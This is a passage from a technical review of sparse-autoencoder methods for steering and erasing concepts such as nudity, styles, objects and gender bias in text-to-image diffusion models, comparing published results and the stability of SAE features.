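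The method drops the TopK step when steering, because TopK cut off information that mattered for both removal and image quality. Every feature with a positive score then contributes, so the method subtracts everything the SAE detects in the phrase rather than a single feature for nudity.

### The arithmetic on a small example

Take an activation of three numbers and a dictionary of three features, for people, nudity and painting, whose directions are the three axes. Let the biases be zero. Suppose the phrase for nudity has the activation (0.5, 2, −1). The encoder sets the negative score to zero, so the strengths are 0.5, 2 and 0. With λ = −0.5, the method adds (−0.25, −1, 0) to every prompt:

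| Prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Painting with some nudity | (2, 1, 3) | (1.75, 0, 3) |
| Painting with a lot of nudity | (2, 3, 3) | (1.75, 2, 3) |
| Painting of a clothed person | (2, 0, 3) | (1.75, −1, 3) |

In the first row, the nudity disappears and the painting stays the same. Subtracting half of the phrase's activation without an SAE would give (1.75, 0, 3.5), which also strengthens the painting component. So the SAE can make a difference here, even though the method uses all of the phrase's features.

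Subtracting a fixed amount works poorly in the other two rows. It removes too little nudity from the second prompt and leaves the third with a negative amount, which no ordinary prompt would produce in this example. Ablating the nudity feature would set the middle number to zero in all three rows.

Kim and Ghadiyaram compared their formula with three versions of the direct arithmetic, and each version either removed less nudity or damaged the picture. But the paper shows this only in example pictures. Without TopK, the decoded vector may also be much longer than the phrase's own activation, so a fair comparison would give the vectors equal length.

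### Results on nudity and violence

The main measure is the share of images in which a detector finds nudity. Kim and Ghadiyaram tested on I2P and four sets of adversarial prompts, which are often near-nonsense strings that still produce nudity.

| Method | I2P | Adversarial sets, average | CLIP match to ordinary prompts | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unmodified | 17.8% | 70–99% (range) | 31.3 | 3.02 |
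| Negative prompt | 0.74% | 27.0% | 30.1 | not given |
| SAFREE | 1.45% | 33.5% | 30.1 | 4.24 |
| TraSCE | 0.45% | 5.8% | 29.9 | 15.62 |
| Concept Steerers | 0.36% | 4.3% | 30.8 | 3.16 |
| MACE (changes the model's weights) | 1.51% | 1.7% | 28.7 | not given |

A negative prompt describes in words what the generator should avoid, and on I2P it comes close to the best methods. Concept Steerers beats TraSCE, another method that leaves the weights unchanged, by about four pictures out of 4,703. Kim and Ghadiyaram also used the I2P prompts to train the SAE and compare settings. The four other dictionary sizes they tried gave rates between 0.47% and 0.53%, slightly worse than TraSCE's.

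The adversarial sets are a better test because the SAE had not been trained on them. Concept Steerers does far better on them than a negative prompt. The 20.01% improvement in the abstract doesn't match the paper's table, where the lead is 29 percentage points over SAFREE and 1.5 over TraSCE. MACE let through less nudity than any of these methods, though it requires fine-tuning and its pictures follow ordinary prompts less closely.

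These are fixed lists of prompts, and an attacker who can keep trying would probably succeed more often. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Mansi, Marzari and Leofante, 2026) measured this effect for three other defences on SD-Turbo. The success rate against TraSCE rose from 0% with 100 attempts to 60% with 10,000, and it was still rising. The paper didn't test Concept Steerers, but the results for Concept Steerers don't rule out a similar rise.

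Violence was much harder to remove. On 750 adversarial prompts, a detector still found it in 43.7% of the pictures when the SAE used its best layer, and in more than 80% when it used layer 8 or earlier.

Steering adds 0.14 seconds per image, which makes the method about five times as fast as TraSCE. It also seems to do little damage to safe images. In a study with 22 volunteers and 50 safe images, participants preferred the steered version 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9%.

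### Changing style

Kim and Ghadiyaram trained another SAE on about 4,000 ChatGPT-written prompts covering 40 photographic styles. Adding "minimalist" to a landscape simplified it, and subtracting it made the picture busier. On SDXL Turbo, which has two text encoders, they again used an SAE trained on the I2P prompts. Adding "winter" took the leaves off a tree, and adding "full shot" turned a close-up of a dog into a picture of the whole animal. They also removed nudity from FLUX pictures by steering the T5-XXL text encoder.

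The evidence for style consists of selected pictures, with no success rates. Strong edits sometimes changed other things too, such as the design of a bench in the winter scene.

### Editing a single word

Concept Steerers changes the whole prompt, so it isn't suited to making just one of two people laugh. *SAEdit* (Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) edits a single token instead. Its SAE, trained on 12 million prompts, works on the final output of T5-XXL and has 65,536 features, about 300 of which are active per token.

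To find the features for laughing, they compare prompts such as "a woman" and "a woman laughing". They divide each feature's highest strength in the second prompt by the sum of its highest strength in the first and a small constant, and keep the features with the largest ratios. This favours features that were absent from the first prompt. With a constant of 0.01, a feature that goes from 0 to 0.2 has a ratio of 20, while one that goes from 1 to 5 has a ratio of about 5. A single pair of prompts gave weak edits, so they combine 100 pairs written by GPT-5 into one direction. They add this direction to the token "woman" and leave the other person's token unchanged.

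The edit starts weak and gets stronger over the denoising steps, which preserves the image's layout. This is consistent with Tinaz and colleagues' finding that the early steps determine where things appear.

In a study of 20 edits, participants preferred SAEdit overall in 70% to 93% of comparisons with four other ways of editing FLUX pictures. The edits fail when they conflict with the generator's learned associations. Adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man, and making a dog green made the photograph look like a cartoon. Kamenetsky and colleagues suspect that the SAE can't fully separate concepts that the generator ties together.

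### Reducing gender bias

Image generators tend to show people in some professions as men and people in others as women. In *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on 257,478 short biographies labelled with a profession and a binary gender. For each of 28 professions, they subtracted the average feature strengths for women from those for men and decoded the difference into a direction. During image generation, they multiplied this direction by a small negative number and added it to the activation of the word for the profession. For professions outside the 28, they used a weighted average of the stored directions.

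The tests covered 83 professions and two kinds of prompt. When the prompt specifies a man or a woman, a mismatch is a picture of the other gender. The composite score in the table, where lower is better, also penalises unequal error rates for men and women. The Inception Score is a rough measure of image quality and variety, where higher is better.

| Model | *k* | Dictionary size relative to activation | Composite mismatch, before → after | Inception Score, before → after |
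|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 32 | 32 times | 1.74 → 0.14 | 16.10 → 15.72 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32 | 32 times | 0.94 → 0.66 | 14.93 → 14.93 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 32 | 48 times | 1.60 → 1.01 | 14.69 → 14.70 |
| SDXL | 64 | 64 times | 0.00 → 1.81 | 13.79 → 10.25 |

The mismatch rates were already low, and on SDXL the method made them worse and clearly reduced the Inception Score.

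The more important test uses prompts that don't mention gender, such as "a photo of a person who works as a psychologist". Skew is the share of pictures showing the more common gender, averaged over professions. Skew fell from 85.2% to 83.5% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a difference of about 14 pictures out of 830. With ten pictures per profession, a generator that chose gender by coin toss would score about 62%, so nearly all of the bias remained. Skew fell more on SDXL, by over 6%, but image quality also suffered on that model.

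Two other methods, SFID and CLIP-clip, left the skew on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at about 84.6%. A third, Prompt Debias, turned nearly all the women into men on that model. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, Prompt Debias had a lower skew than Wu and colleagues' method, 76.6% against 82.5%, but produced many more mismatches.

One of the paper's comparisons casts doubt on the role of gender in these results. When the team replaced the difference between men and women with their average, which should mostly represent the profession, the skew was within 1.5 percentage points of the main method's on all three models tested, and slightly lower on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Part of the small improvement may therefore come from disturbing the word for the job in any direction.

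Another problem is that the formula always subtracts the male average and adds the female one, whatever the profession. This should reduce the skew for plumbers, but it would increase the skew for jobs that the generator already draws mostly as women. The published averages over 83 professions would hide this.

### Labelling features automatically

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) steered with individual features and named them by their effects. They trained an SAE on the second-to-last layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder and kept the features that were active on nouns, adjectives and adverbs in image captions, about 10% of all features. They then generated pictures with and without each feature and asked a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, for keywords describing the difference. The labels range from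 concrete ones, such as "desert", "elderly" and "blonde hair", to vague ones, such as "creative expression".

To check the labels, Olson and colleagues measured CLIP similarity for 100 combinations of prompt and label. Steered pictures had a similarity of 0.216 to the original prompt and 0.228 to the same prompt with the label added. The difference is statistically significant, but adding the label might also have raised the similarity for unsteered pictures, and they don't report that comparison. Steering reduced similarity to the original prompt from 0.264 to 0.216, a drop four times as large as the gain from adding the label. The features change pictures roughly as their labels describe, but much of the original prompt is lost.

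Olson and colleagues found Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has three text encoders, much harder to steer. They trained one SAE on the output of all three, and many of its features had no clear meaning. Kamenetsky and colleagues got convincing pictures from the same generator by editing only its T5 tokens, so the difficulty may come partly from treating the three encoders as one.

### Distortion before any steering

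Some methods edit the feature strengths and then replace the whole activation with the decoder's output, which discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Mansi and colleagues ran into this problem while trying to move prompts towards or away from a concept. They trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 features and *k* = 32 on SDXL Turbo's text embeddings for 3.85 million tokens.

For the prompt "A melting clock on top of a table", replacing the embeddings with their reconstructions distorted the picture before any feature had been changed, even though the reconstruction error was only 0.00006. The cosine similarity between the embeddings and their reconstructions was 0.95, which means the error was at least 31% as long as the original vector. Turning down the clock feature removed the clock from the already distorted picture.

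They switched to a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to tell prompts that contain the concept from prompts that don't. Its weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction $d$, and steering removes some of the activation's component along it:

$$x' = x - s\,(x \cdot d)\,d$$

In the example with three numbers, let $d$ be the nudity axis and $s = 1$. All three prompts then end up at (2, 0, 3), so the probe removes exactly as much nudity as each prompt contains. In the clock example, the probe changed the picture more cleanly than the SAE did. However, the probe needs labelled prompts for each new concept, while an SAE needs training only once.

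This comparison is a useful warning, but it rests on one published prompt and one SAE. Kamenetsky and colleagues also pass their edited token through the decoder, and their images still look good. They replace only one token, and their SAE was trained on about 200 times as much data and has nine times as many active features per token.

Concept Steerers avoids this distortion because it adds to the original activation instead of replacing it. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026) likewise decodes only the change in the features. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026), which mostly steers inside the denoising network, moves the activation only part of the way towards the SAE's output. On FLUX it goes 20% of the way by default, to avoid garbled images.

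In *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025) use the SAE only when the size of the reconstruction error suggests that the prompt contains something they want to erase. They erased 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 by suppressing features that were active on those names but not on a list of concepts to keep. A face detector no longer recognised any of the 50, while pictures of 100 other celebrities showed no measurable change. Most prompts for the other celebrities presumably bypassed the SAE, so the lack of change mainly reflects how well the bypass works and doesn't show that the suppressed features belong only to the erased names.

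### What a text feature can explain

A text encoder runs before the denoising network starts, so its features have the same strengths for every picture made from the same prompt. They can't explain why a dog stands on the left in one picture and on the right in another. A feature for "dog" also doesn't show anything about how the network draws one.

As with edits inside the denoising network, successful steering doesn't show that the original picture depended on the feature. Many I2P prompts contain no request for nudity but still lead to it. Concept Steerers reduces the nudity, but it subtracts the same vector from every prompt, so the result doesn't show that the text encoder represented nudity in those prompts. Measuring how strongly the features activate on the prompts would be a more direct test.

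The same uncertainty applies to gender bias. The prompt "a person who works as a plumber" doesn't specify a man. The text encoder may add the association between plumbers and men, or the denoising network may have learned it from pictures of plumbers. Editing the text representation could have a small effect because the association is in the denoising network, or because the direction was poorly chosen.

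Testing the same edit on several generators can help to separate the text encoder's role from the generator's. Kamenetsky and colleagues used the same directions in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 with similar results, which suggests that the directions represent the meaning of the prompt rather than a quirk of one generator. But a shared text encoder doesn't guarantee the same effect. *TEA* (2026) removes explicit content by retraining the text encoders, without an SAE. When encoders retrained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 were moved into FLUX, 48% of the adversarial prompts in one set still succeeded, well above the rates for Stable Diffusion.

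## Removing objects and styles from generated images

When Surkov and colleagues subtracted a laptop's features from an SDXL Turbo picture, the laptop often reappeared somewhere else. Concept erasure has the stricter goal of stopping the generator from drawing laptops, whatever the prompt, while leaving it able to draw everything else. This is the hardest practical test of the idea that features can control what a generator draws, because a feature that represents only part of a dog can add something convincingly dog-like to a picture, but removing it leaves the rest of the dog.

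### UnlearnCanvas and its three accuracies

Most of the evidence comes from one benchmark, *UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024). *UnlearnCanvas* reviewed ten earlier erasure methods and found that each study had picked its own short list of concepts, and that none had measured what else the generator lost when a style was removed. Styles were also hard to score. A classifier trained on real paintings recognised the style in only 56.7% of the pictures from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model.

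To get cleaner labels, UnlearnCanvas used a commercial service to redraw 400 photographs, 20 for each of 20 kinds of object, in 60 artistic styles. It then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results and trained classifiers to name the object and the style in a picture. The style classifier correctly identifies the style in about 98% of the fine-tuned generator's pictures. Later studies use 50 of the styles, with prompts such as "An image of Dogs in Cartoon style".

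The benchmark reports three accuracies. If the task is to erase dogs, they are:

- **Removal:** the share of pictures prompted with "dogs" in which the classifier no longer sees a dog.
- **Same-kind retention:** how often it still recognises the other 19 objects when the prompt names them.
- **Other-kind retention:** how often it still recognises the styles.

Studies usually average the three scores. A method that does nothing averages about 67%, because it scores near 0% for removal and near 100% for the other two. ESD and UCE, two older methods that edit the generator's weights, average 64% and 56% on objects, which is worse than leaving the generator unchanged.

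Removal also doesn't measure image quality, so an image with a grey blob where the dog should be counts as a success, just as a clean empty landscape does.

### How SAeUron erases a concept

For *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained SAEs on activations from the benchmark's fine-tuned generator, using all 50 denoising steps together. One SAE handles styles and another handles objects, each at a single cross-attention block. Cywiński and Deja chose the blocks by removing each one in turn and checking which removal most damaged the styles or the objects. Lei and Yao later also trained on all denoising steps together, but for several blocks at once.

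The training pictures came from 81,600 prompts, which used each of 1,600 short descriptions of the objects once on its own and once in each of the 50 styles. Both dictionaries have 20,480 features, with *k* = 32, and explain 80% to 82% of the variance.

Erasing dogs then takes four steps:

1. Score every feature at every denoising step. If $\mu_i$ is the feature's average strength on pictures of dogs and $\nu_i$ its average on other pictures, the score is

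$$s_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\sum_j \mu_j} - \frac{\nu_i}{\sum_j \nu_j}$$

2. Select the features whose scores exceed a threshold. The threshold differs from concept to concept.
3. While the generator runs, find the patches where a selected feature is stronger than its average over all pictures. There, replace its strength $f_i$ with $\gamma \mu_i f_i$, where γ is a negative multiplier.
4. Decode the new strengths, add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and pass the result to the next block.

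The score is the same difference in shares that RIEBench uses. With four invented features it looks like this:

| Feature | Average on dogs | Share | Average on other pictures | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog face | 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Fur | 3 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Grass | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Outlines | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.60 | −0.20 |

The outline feature is the strongest on dogs, but it scores lowest because it takes up an even larger share elsewhere. A high threshold selects only the dog-face feature. Lowering it adds the fur feature, and removing both erases more of the dog but also damages images of cats and bears.

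If the dog-face feature has a strength of 3 in a patch on a dog's head, its average strength is 2, and γ is −5, the new strength is −5 × 2 × 3 = −30. This lowers the strength by 33, compared with 3 for ablation. Cywiński and Deja describe the average as normalising the multiplier, but their formula multiplies by it, so the change is even larger for a feature that is usually strong.

The mildest multiplier chosen for any object was −5, for frogs, while six of the 20 objects got −30. The number of selected features also varied, from one for cats to 30 for trees and waterfalls.

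### Results for styles and objects

SAeUron removes styles at a rate of 95.8%, and the generator keeps 99.1% of the other styles and 99.4% of the objects. Removing each style took only one feature.

Objects are harder to remove than styles. Removal is 78.8%, so the classifier still detects the erased object in about a fifth of the pictures. Same-kind and other-kind retention are both about 95.5%. SalUn, which retrains a selected part of the generator's weights, has a higher average on objects (94.3% against 90.0%) but a lower one on styles (90.6% against 98.1%). Cywiński and Deja also had trouble erasing one concept while keeping a similar one, and erasing abstract concepts that have no distinct look.

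The method works better on concepts in the SAE's training data. When Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on 25 of the 50 styles, removal was 99.8% for those and 51.0% for the other 25. They take the second figure as a sign that the SAE generalises, which it does to some extent. But erasing one of the untrained styles also cut the retention of other styles to 67.4%, so some of the removal may be general damage.

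### Using labels to train the features

SAeUron's SAEs learn without labels, so they can spread a concept over many features or use one feature for several concepts. Two later methods each address one of these problems by using labels during training. No one has to label the pictures by hand, because the prompt specifies which object and style each picture should contain.

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *SAEmnesia*, tried to bind each concept to one feature. They start from an SAE trained in the ordinary way, assign each concept to the feature with the highest SAeUron score, and continue training with extra terms in the loss. The main one is

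$$\log(1 + e^{-v})$$

where *v* is the assigned feature's score before TopK, on an activation from a picture of the concept. At *v* = 0 this loss is 0.69, and at *v* = 3 it is only 0.05, so training pushes the feature to respond strongly. An L1 penalty discourages other activity, and another term discourages object features from rising and falling together with style features.

For flowers, the highest feature score rose from 0.017 to 0.040, and one feature now stood out clearly from the rest. But every patch of a flower picture carries the label "flowers", so the loss also rewards the flower feature for responding to the background.

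Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, let a concept use many features but train the SAE to give different concepts different patterns of features. Their method, SAEParate, first averages the feature scores over each picture. Patches that pay more cross-attention to the concept's words count for more, which reduces the influence of the background. It then scales each average to length 1, giving a vector $u$, and adds a contrastive loss. For two pictures *i* and *j* of the same concept, the loss is

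$$-\log \frac{e^{u_i \cdot u_j / \tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{u_i \cdot u_k / \tau}}$$

with τ = 0.07. Suppose the two dog pictures have a similarity of 0.9, and the only other picture in the batch, of a cat, has a similarity of 0.8 to the first. The loss is about 0.21. If the cat's similarity falls to 0.2, the loss is almost zero. Training therefore separates dogs from cats even where sharing features would reconstruct both perfectly well.

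SAEParate also gives the encoder an extra layer to separate patterns that a single matrix can't. In a smaller experiment, the contrastive loss alone raised removal from 58% to 84%. The extra layer alone lowered it to 48%, but using both raised it to 96%.

### What the labels improved

The published results for erasing objects are as follows:

| Method | Removal | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Average |
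|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, original figures | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 90.0% |
| SAeUron, re-run for *SAEmnesia* | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% | 82.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| SAEParate | 95.2% | 95.9% | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| SalUn (changes the weights) | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% | 94.3% |

Cassano and colleagues report that SAEmnesia scores 9.2 percentage points higher than SAeUron, but they compare it with their own run of SAeUron's public code. The gain over SAeUron's original figures is about 1.6 points. Compared with those figures, SAEmnesia removes far more objects but keeps fewer of the styles.

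SAEmnesia's clearer practical advantage is that it needs less tuning. It has one feature per concept, so only the multiplier has to be set, which takes seven trials per concept, compared with 210 for SAeUron's full search. Erasing many objects at once still causes a lot of damage. When SAEmnesia erased nine objects, removal was 92.4%, compared with 64% for SAeUron, but average retention fell to 60.9%.

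SAEParate improves on both methods with little loss of retention. Its advantage is largest when erasing a combination, such as dogs in cartoon style, while keeping dogs in other styles and other things in cartoon style. It averages 94.5% across four accuracy measures for this task, against 65.7% for SalUn, 56.9% for SAeUron and 51.6% for an adapted SAEmnesia. SAeUron scores 17% for keeping the shared style, and SAEmnesia scores 11% for keeping the shared object.

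The comparison favours SAEParate somewhat, because its training treated the target combinations as separate concepts and made them at least a fifth of every batch. SAeUron's training did neither. Labels alone don't explain the result, though, since the adapted SAEmnesia also had a label for each combination and did worst of the four.

If SAEmnesia has a single feature for flowers, that is partly because it was trained with labels to have one. The feature is therefore weaker evidence that Stable Diffusion itself represents flowers as one unit than a feature learned without labels would be.

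### Activations that steering pushes out of range

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), three of whom had worked on SAEmnesia, later criticized this whole approach, including SAEmnesia itself. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* argues that SAE features are good at detecting an object but bad at removing it.

They examined the SAEs from SAeUron and SAEmnesia, the SDXL Turbo SAE for the up.0.1 block, and G-SAE, a method for training with labels that they adapted from language models. For each, they recorded activations with and without steering, then measured how many steered values and vector lengths fell outside their original distributions. The table gives these results for the median multiplier and the share of pictures with visible artifacts when each method used its own settings.

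| SAE | Values out of range | Lengths out of range | Pictures with artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| SDXL Turbo | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% |

Without steering, the artifact rate was 2% for Stable Diffusion and 1% for SDXL Turbo. Ordinary activations had lengths of around 100, while some steered ones reached 1,000, as expected from a rule that can turn a strength of 3 into −30.

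Out-of-distribution activations are a plausible cause of the artifacts, but the two aren't closely correlated. G-SAE produced the fewest artifacts of the four even though nearly all of its steered activations had abnormal lengths.

A vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, counted the artifacts, with instructions to look for grey or black patches, nearly uniform pictures and ghostly silhouettes. On a sample of 150 pictures, 18 volunteers found artifacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's results, whereas Qwen2-VL found them in 39.5%.

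### Replacing the patches instead

Cassano and colleagues' alternative uses the SAE only to find the object:

1. At each denoising step, mark every patch where at least one of the concept's features is stronger than its average.
2. Mark the neighbouring patches as well.
3. Overwrite each marked patch's activation with that of a random unmarked patch from the same picture and step.

This needs no multiplier and no search for one. A small example shows why it keeps activations in their normal range. Let the three numbers in an activation stand for horse, grass and sky, and let the horse feature have an average strength of 2 on pictures of horses:

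| Edit | Activation of a horse patch | Length |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 0) | 3.2 |
| Ablation | (0, 1, 0) | 1.0 |
| Multiplier of −5 | (−30, 1, 0) | 30.0 |
| Replacement with a grass patch | (0, 4, 0) | 4.0 |

The replacement is an activation that the network produced, but it may now be in an odd place, such as one from the sky in the middle of a field.

Replacement left artifacts in 8.0% of the SDXL Turbo pictures, 15.5% of SAEmnesia's, 16.3% of SAeUron's and 22.5% of G-SAE's, well below the rates for steering. The question given to Qwen2-VL might have missed other flaws, such as a jumbled scene, but people also preferred the pictures made by replacement. In 1,183 comparisons with SAEmnesia's steering, they chose replacement 74.8% of the time and steering 3.6%, and called both pictures bad 19.5% of the time.

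The benchmark accuracies improved less dramatically:

| SAE | Edit | Removal | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | Steering | 87.16% | 85.57% | 74.14% | 82.29% |
| SAeUron | Replacement | 85.37% | 81.14% | 86.55% | 84.35% |
| SAEmnesia | Steering | 94.65% | 91.39% | 88.48% | 91.51% |
| SAEmnesia | Replacement | 91.37% | 91.92% | 97.97% | 93.45% |
| G-SAE | Steering | 78.14% | 96.14% | 95.56% | 89.94% |
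| G-SAE | Replacement | 94.02% | 96.11% | 95.87% | 95.33% |

For SAeUron and SAEmnesia, replacement removes slightly fewer objects and preserves the style much better. Only G-SAE gains on removal.

The best average, 95.33%, is 3.82 points above SAEmnesia, which Cassano and colleagues treat as the best earlier SAE method for objects. Replacement adds only 1.94 points when applied to SAEmnesia, so part of the gain comes from changing the SAE. Their comparison omits SAEParate, which steers with a multiplier and averages 95.12%, a difference within the margin of error of about one point. The accuracies therefore don't show that replacement removes objects better than the best steering does, and the case for replacement depends on picture quality.

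When SAEmnesia used a single feature to remove nudity, switching from steering to replacement also reduced the share of pictures with artifacts from 98% to 39.7%, and the number of exposed body parts that a detector found from 47 to 27. Prompts written to bring back an erased concept weaken all of these methods to some degree.

### Where detection falls short

In the example pictures, the marked patches are scattered during the early, noisy steps and later concentrate on the object. The removal rates are indirect evidence that the features mark most of the object, but Cassano and colleagues don't compare the patches with a hand-drawn or automatic outline.

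SAeUron's removal rate drops from 85% to 49% when the neighbouring patches are left out, because they still contain enough information for the network to redraw the object. G-SAE's rate stays within a point of 93% either way. How much of an object the features cover therefore depends heavily on how the SAE was trained.

The effect of replacement also depends on the object. With SAeUron's features, replacement cut the artifact rate from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds and from 74.5% to 5.9% for bears, but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs. The rate for humans stayed at 31.4%.

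The clearest failure was on SDXL Turbo, where steering removed only 13.9% of the objects and replacement removed 14.4%. The choice of block may explain this, because up.0.1 mainly affects colour and texture. In Baker's tests, down.2.1 and up.0.0 worked better for removing objects. Another possible reason is that later layers still receive a prompt that names the object.

Another result suggests that the benchmark is not sensitive to what fills the marked patches. When Cassano and colleagues filled them with random noise, SAEmnesia averaged 89.9%, only about one point lower than with patches from the same picture. Copying the nearest unmarked patch was worse than either, probably because that patch often still contained traces of the object.

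### The features or the rescaling

These experiments mostly show that multiplying a feature by a large negative number works poorly. They don't establish that SAE features can detect concepts but not control them. The multipliers the team tried for SAeUron and SAEmnesia run from −1 to −30, so they don't include zero, which would be plain ablation.

Smaller corrections can work. SAEParate removes 99.6% of styles by changing one feature with a multiplier of −0.1, which is close to ablation unless the feature is usually very strong. The accuracies don't measure artifacts, but such a small change is much less likely to cause them.

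The result was different for objects. When Cassano and colleagues tried weaker multipliers on horses, the horses remained with both SAeUron and SAEmnesia. If the selected features contained everything the network uses to draw a horse, bringing them near zero should have been enough to remove it. Some of this information is probably in features that the method didn't select, in the 18% of the variance that the SAE misses, or in blocks that the edit doesn't touch. A large negative value may compensate for these missing parts. The rescaling causes much of the damage to the picture, but it was probably needed because the selected features were incomplete.

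Replacement avoids this problem because it discards everything at a patch, including whatever the SAE failed to capture. For the same reason, its success is weak evidence that any one feature controls the object. It also doesn't show that an SAE is needed to find the patches. A cross-attention map or a simple classifier might find them just as well, and the natural next experiment would be to compare these methods with the SAE.

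### Erasing a person with a bounded edit

*Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, from November 2026, edits the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to erase a celebrity without also erasing similar people.

For each token, the method measures how far the features are shifted towards the celebrity, relative to the average for everyone else, and subtracts only that amount. Mansi and colleagues' linear probe works similarly, but this method leaves a token unchanged if it is already on the other side of the average.

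The tests covered eight celebrities. A face-recognition network compared portraits made before and after the edit. Similarity averaged 0.160 for the erased person (38 faces) and 0.760 for related people (56 faces), such as Messi when the target was Ronaldo. The low score for the erased person is weaker evidence of erasure than it looks, because for some celebrities the unmodified generator's portraits match each other at only about 0.15 when the prompt is reworded.

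The study also applied the same bounded rule directly to the text encoder's activations, without an SAE. This erased the target slightly more strongly but preserved related people's faces less well (similarity was 0.722, versus 0.848 with SAE features). The features therefore made this edit more selective, an advantage the patch-replacement experiments couldn't test.

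## Stability of the features and comparison with simpler methods

A feature can have an accurate label and produce a convincing edit even if a second SAE trained on the same network would not contain it, or if the network's own neurons would give equally good labels and edits.

The best tests of these problems use language models, though a few use vision encoders, which are networks that turn images into vectors.

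### Training the same SAE twice

An SAE's starting weights depend on the random seed. To compare two trained SAEs, researchers take each feature's direction in one and find the closest direction in the other. They usually count the pair as a match if the cosine similarity is at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees or less. A match this close is unlikely to happen by chance, because two random directions in a space of a thousand dimensions are nearly always within a few degrees of a right angle.

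*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used a stricter version, in which the encoder and decoder must also match a feature to the same partner. Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M with the same data in the same order, shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unmatched features had good labels, so a single SAE misses interpretable features that another run would have found.

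The overlap decreases with a larger dictionary or *k* and increases with longer training. A larger dictionary may also replace one general feature with several specific ones. If the same trends hold for other models, the SDXL Turbo SAEs with 5,120 features and *k* = 10 should be more stable than Goodfire's SAE for Evo 2, which has 32,768 features and *k* = 64.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The features look more stable than in Paulo and Belrose's results, probably because the matching rule is looser and the dictionaries are half the size. More training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of the features were still unstable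 after 10 billion tokens.

Stability also depends on the type of SAE. With an L1 penalty, only 0.3% of the features were unstable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK at about the same number of active features. BatchTopK was no more stable than TopK. Most of the SAEs on DNA models and image generators use TopK or BatchTopK, so they probably have the same instability.

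Researchers would have to train a second SAE on Evo 2 to find out whether f/19746, the prophage feature, reappears. The feature detects prophages either way, but if it appeared in only one of twenty SAE training runs, it would be a poor candidate for a unit that Evo 2 itself uses.

### Why some features don't return

Two SAEs can describe the same activations equally well with different features. Suppose the activations vary only within a plane. One SAE covers the plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each can reconstruct any point in the plane exactly, using at most two features. Every direction in the first SAE is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour in the second (a cosine similarity of 0.5), so none of the features match.

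Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features of one SAE pointed in unpredictable directions, but together they occupied roughly the same part of the activation space as another SAE's unstable features. They also built artificial data in which some of the true features shared a plane. SAEs recovered the features in that plane in only about a quarter of the runs, but recovered the others almost every time. This shows that the explanation can work, though not that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

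The unstable features also matter less. In GPT-2, they were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their labels more often described fragments of words. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. If DNA models behave the same way, features for rare, short patterns of bases would be the first to check for instability.

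It may be possible to check a feature's stability without retraining the autoencoder. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that how tightly other features crowd around a feature predicts its stability better than any of five other statistics that are also available from one training run. A classifier trained on the smallest Pythia model also worked on larger Pythia models and on GPT-2, but these are all language models, which are very different from DNA models.

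Even features that match between SAEs can behave differently when ablated. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ablated features that respond to a single word, which are the easiest to match. With one family of SAEs, the word almost always returned to near its old rank in the model's predictions, as if other features had compensated. With two other families, its rank did not recover. This difference appeared even when the underlying language model was the same, so an ablation result, such as Ali's on transcription factors, may partly reflect how the researcher trained the SAE.

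### Archetypal SAEs

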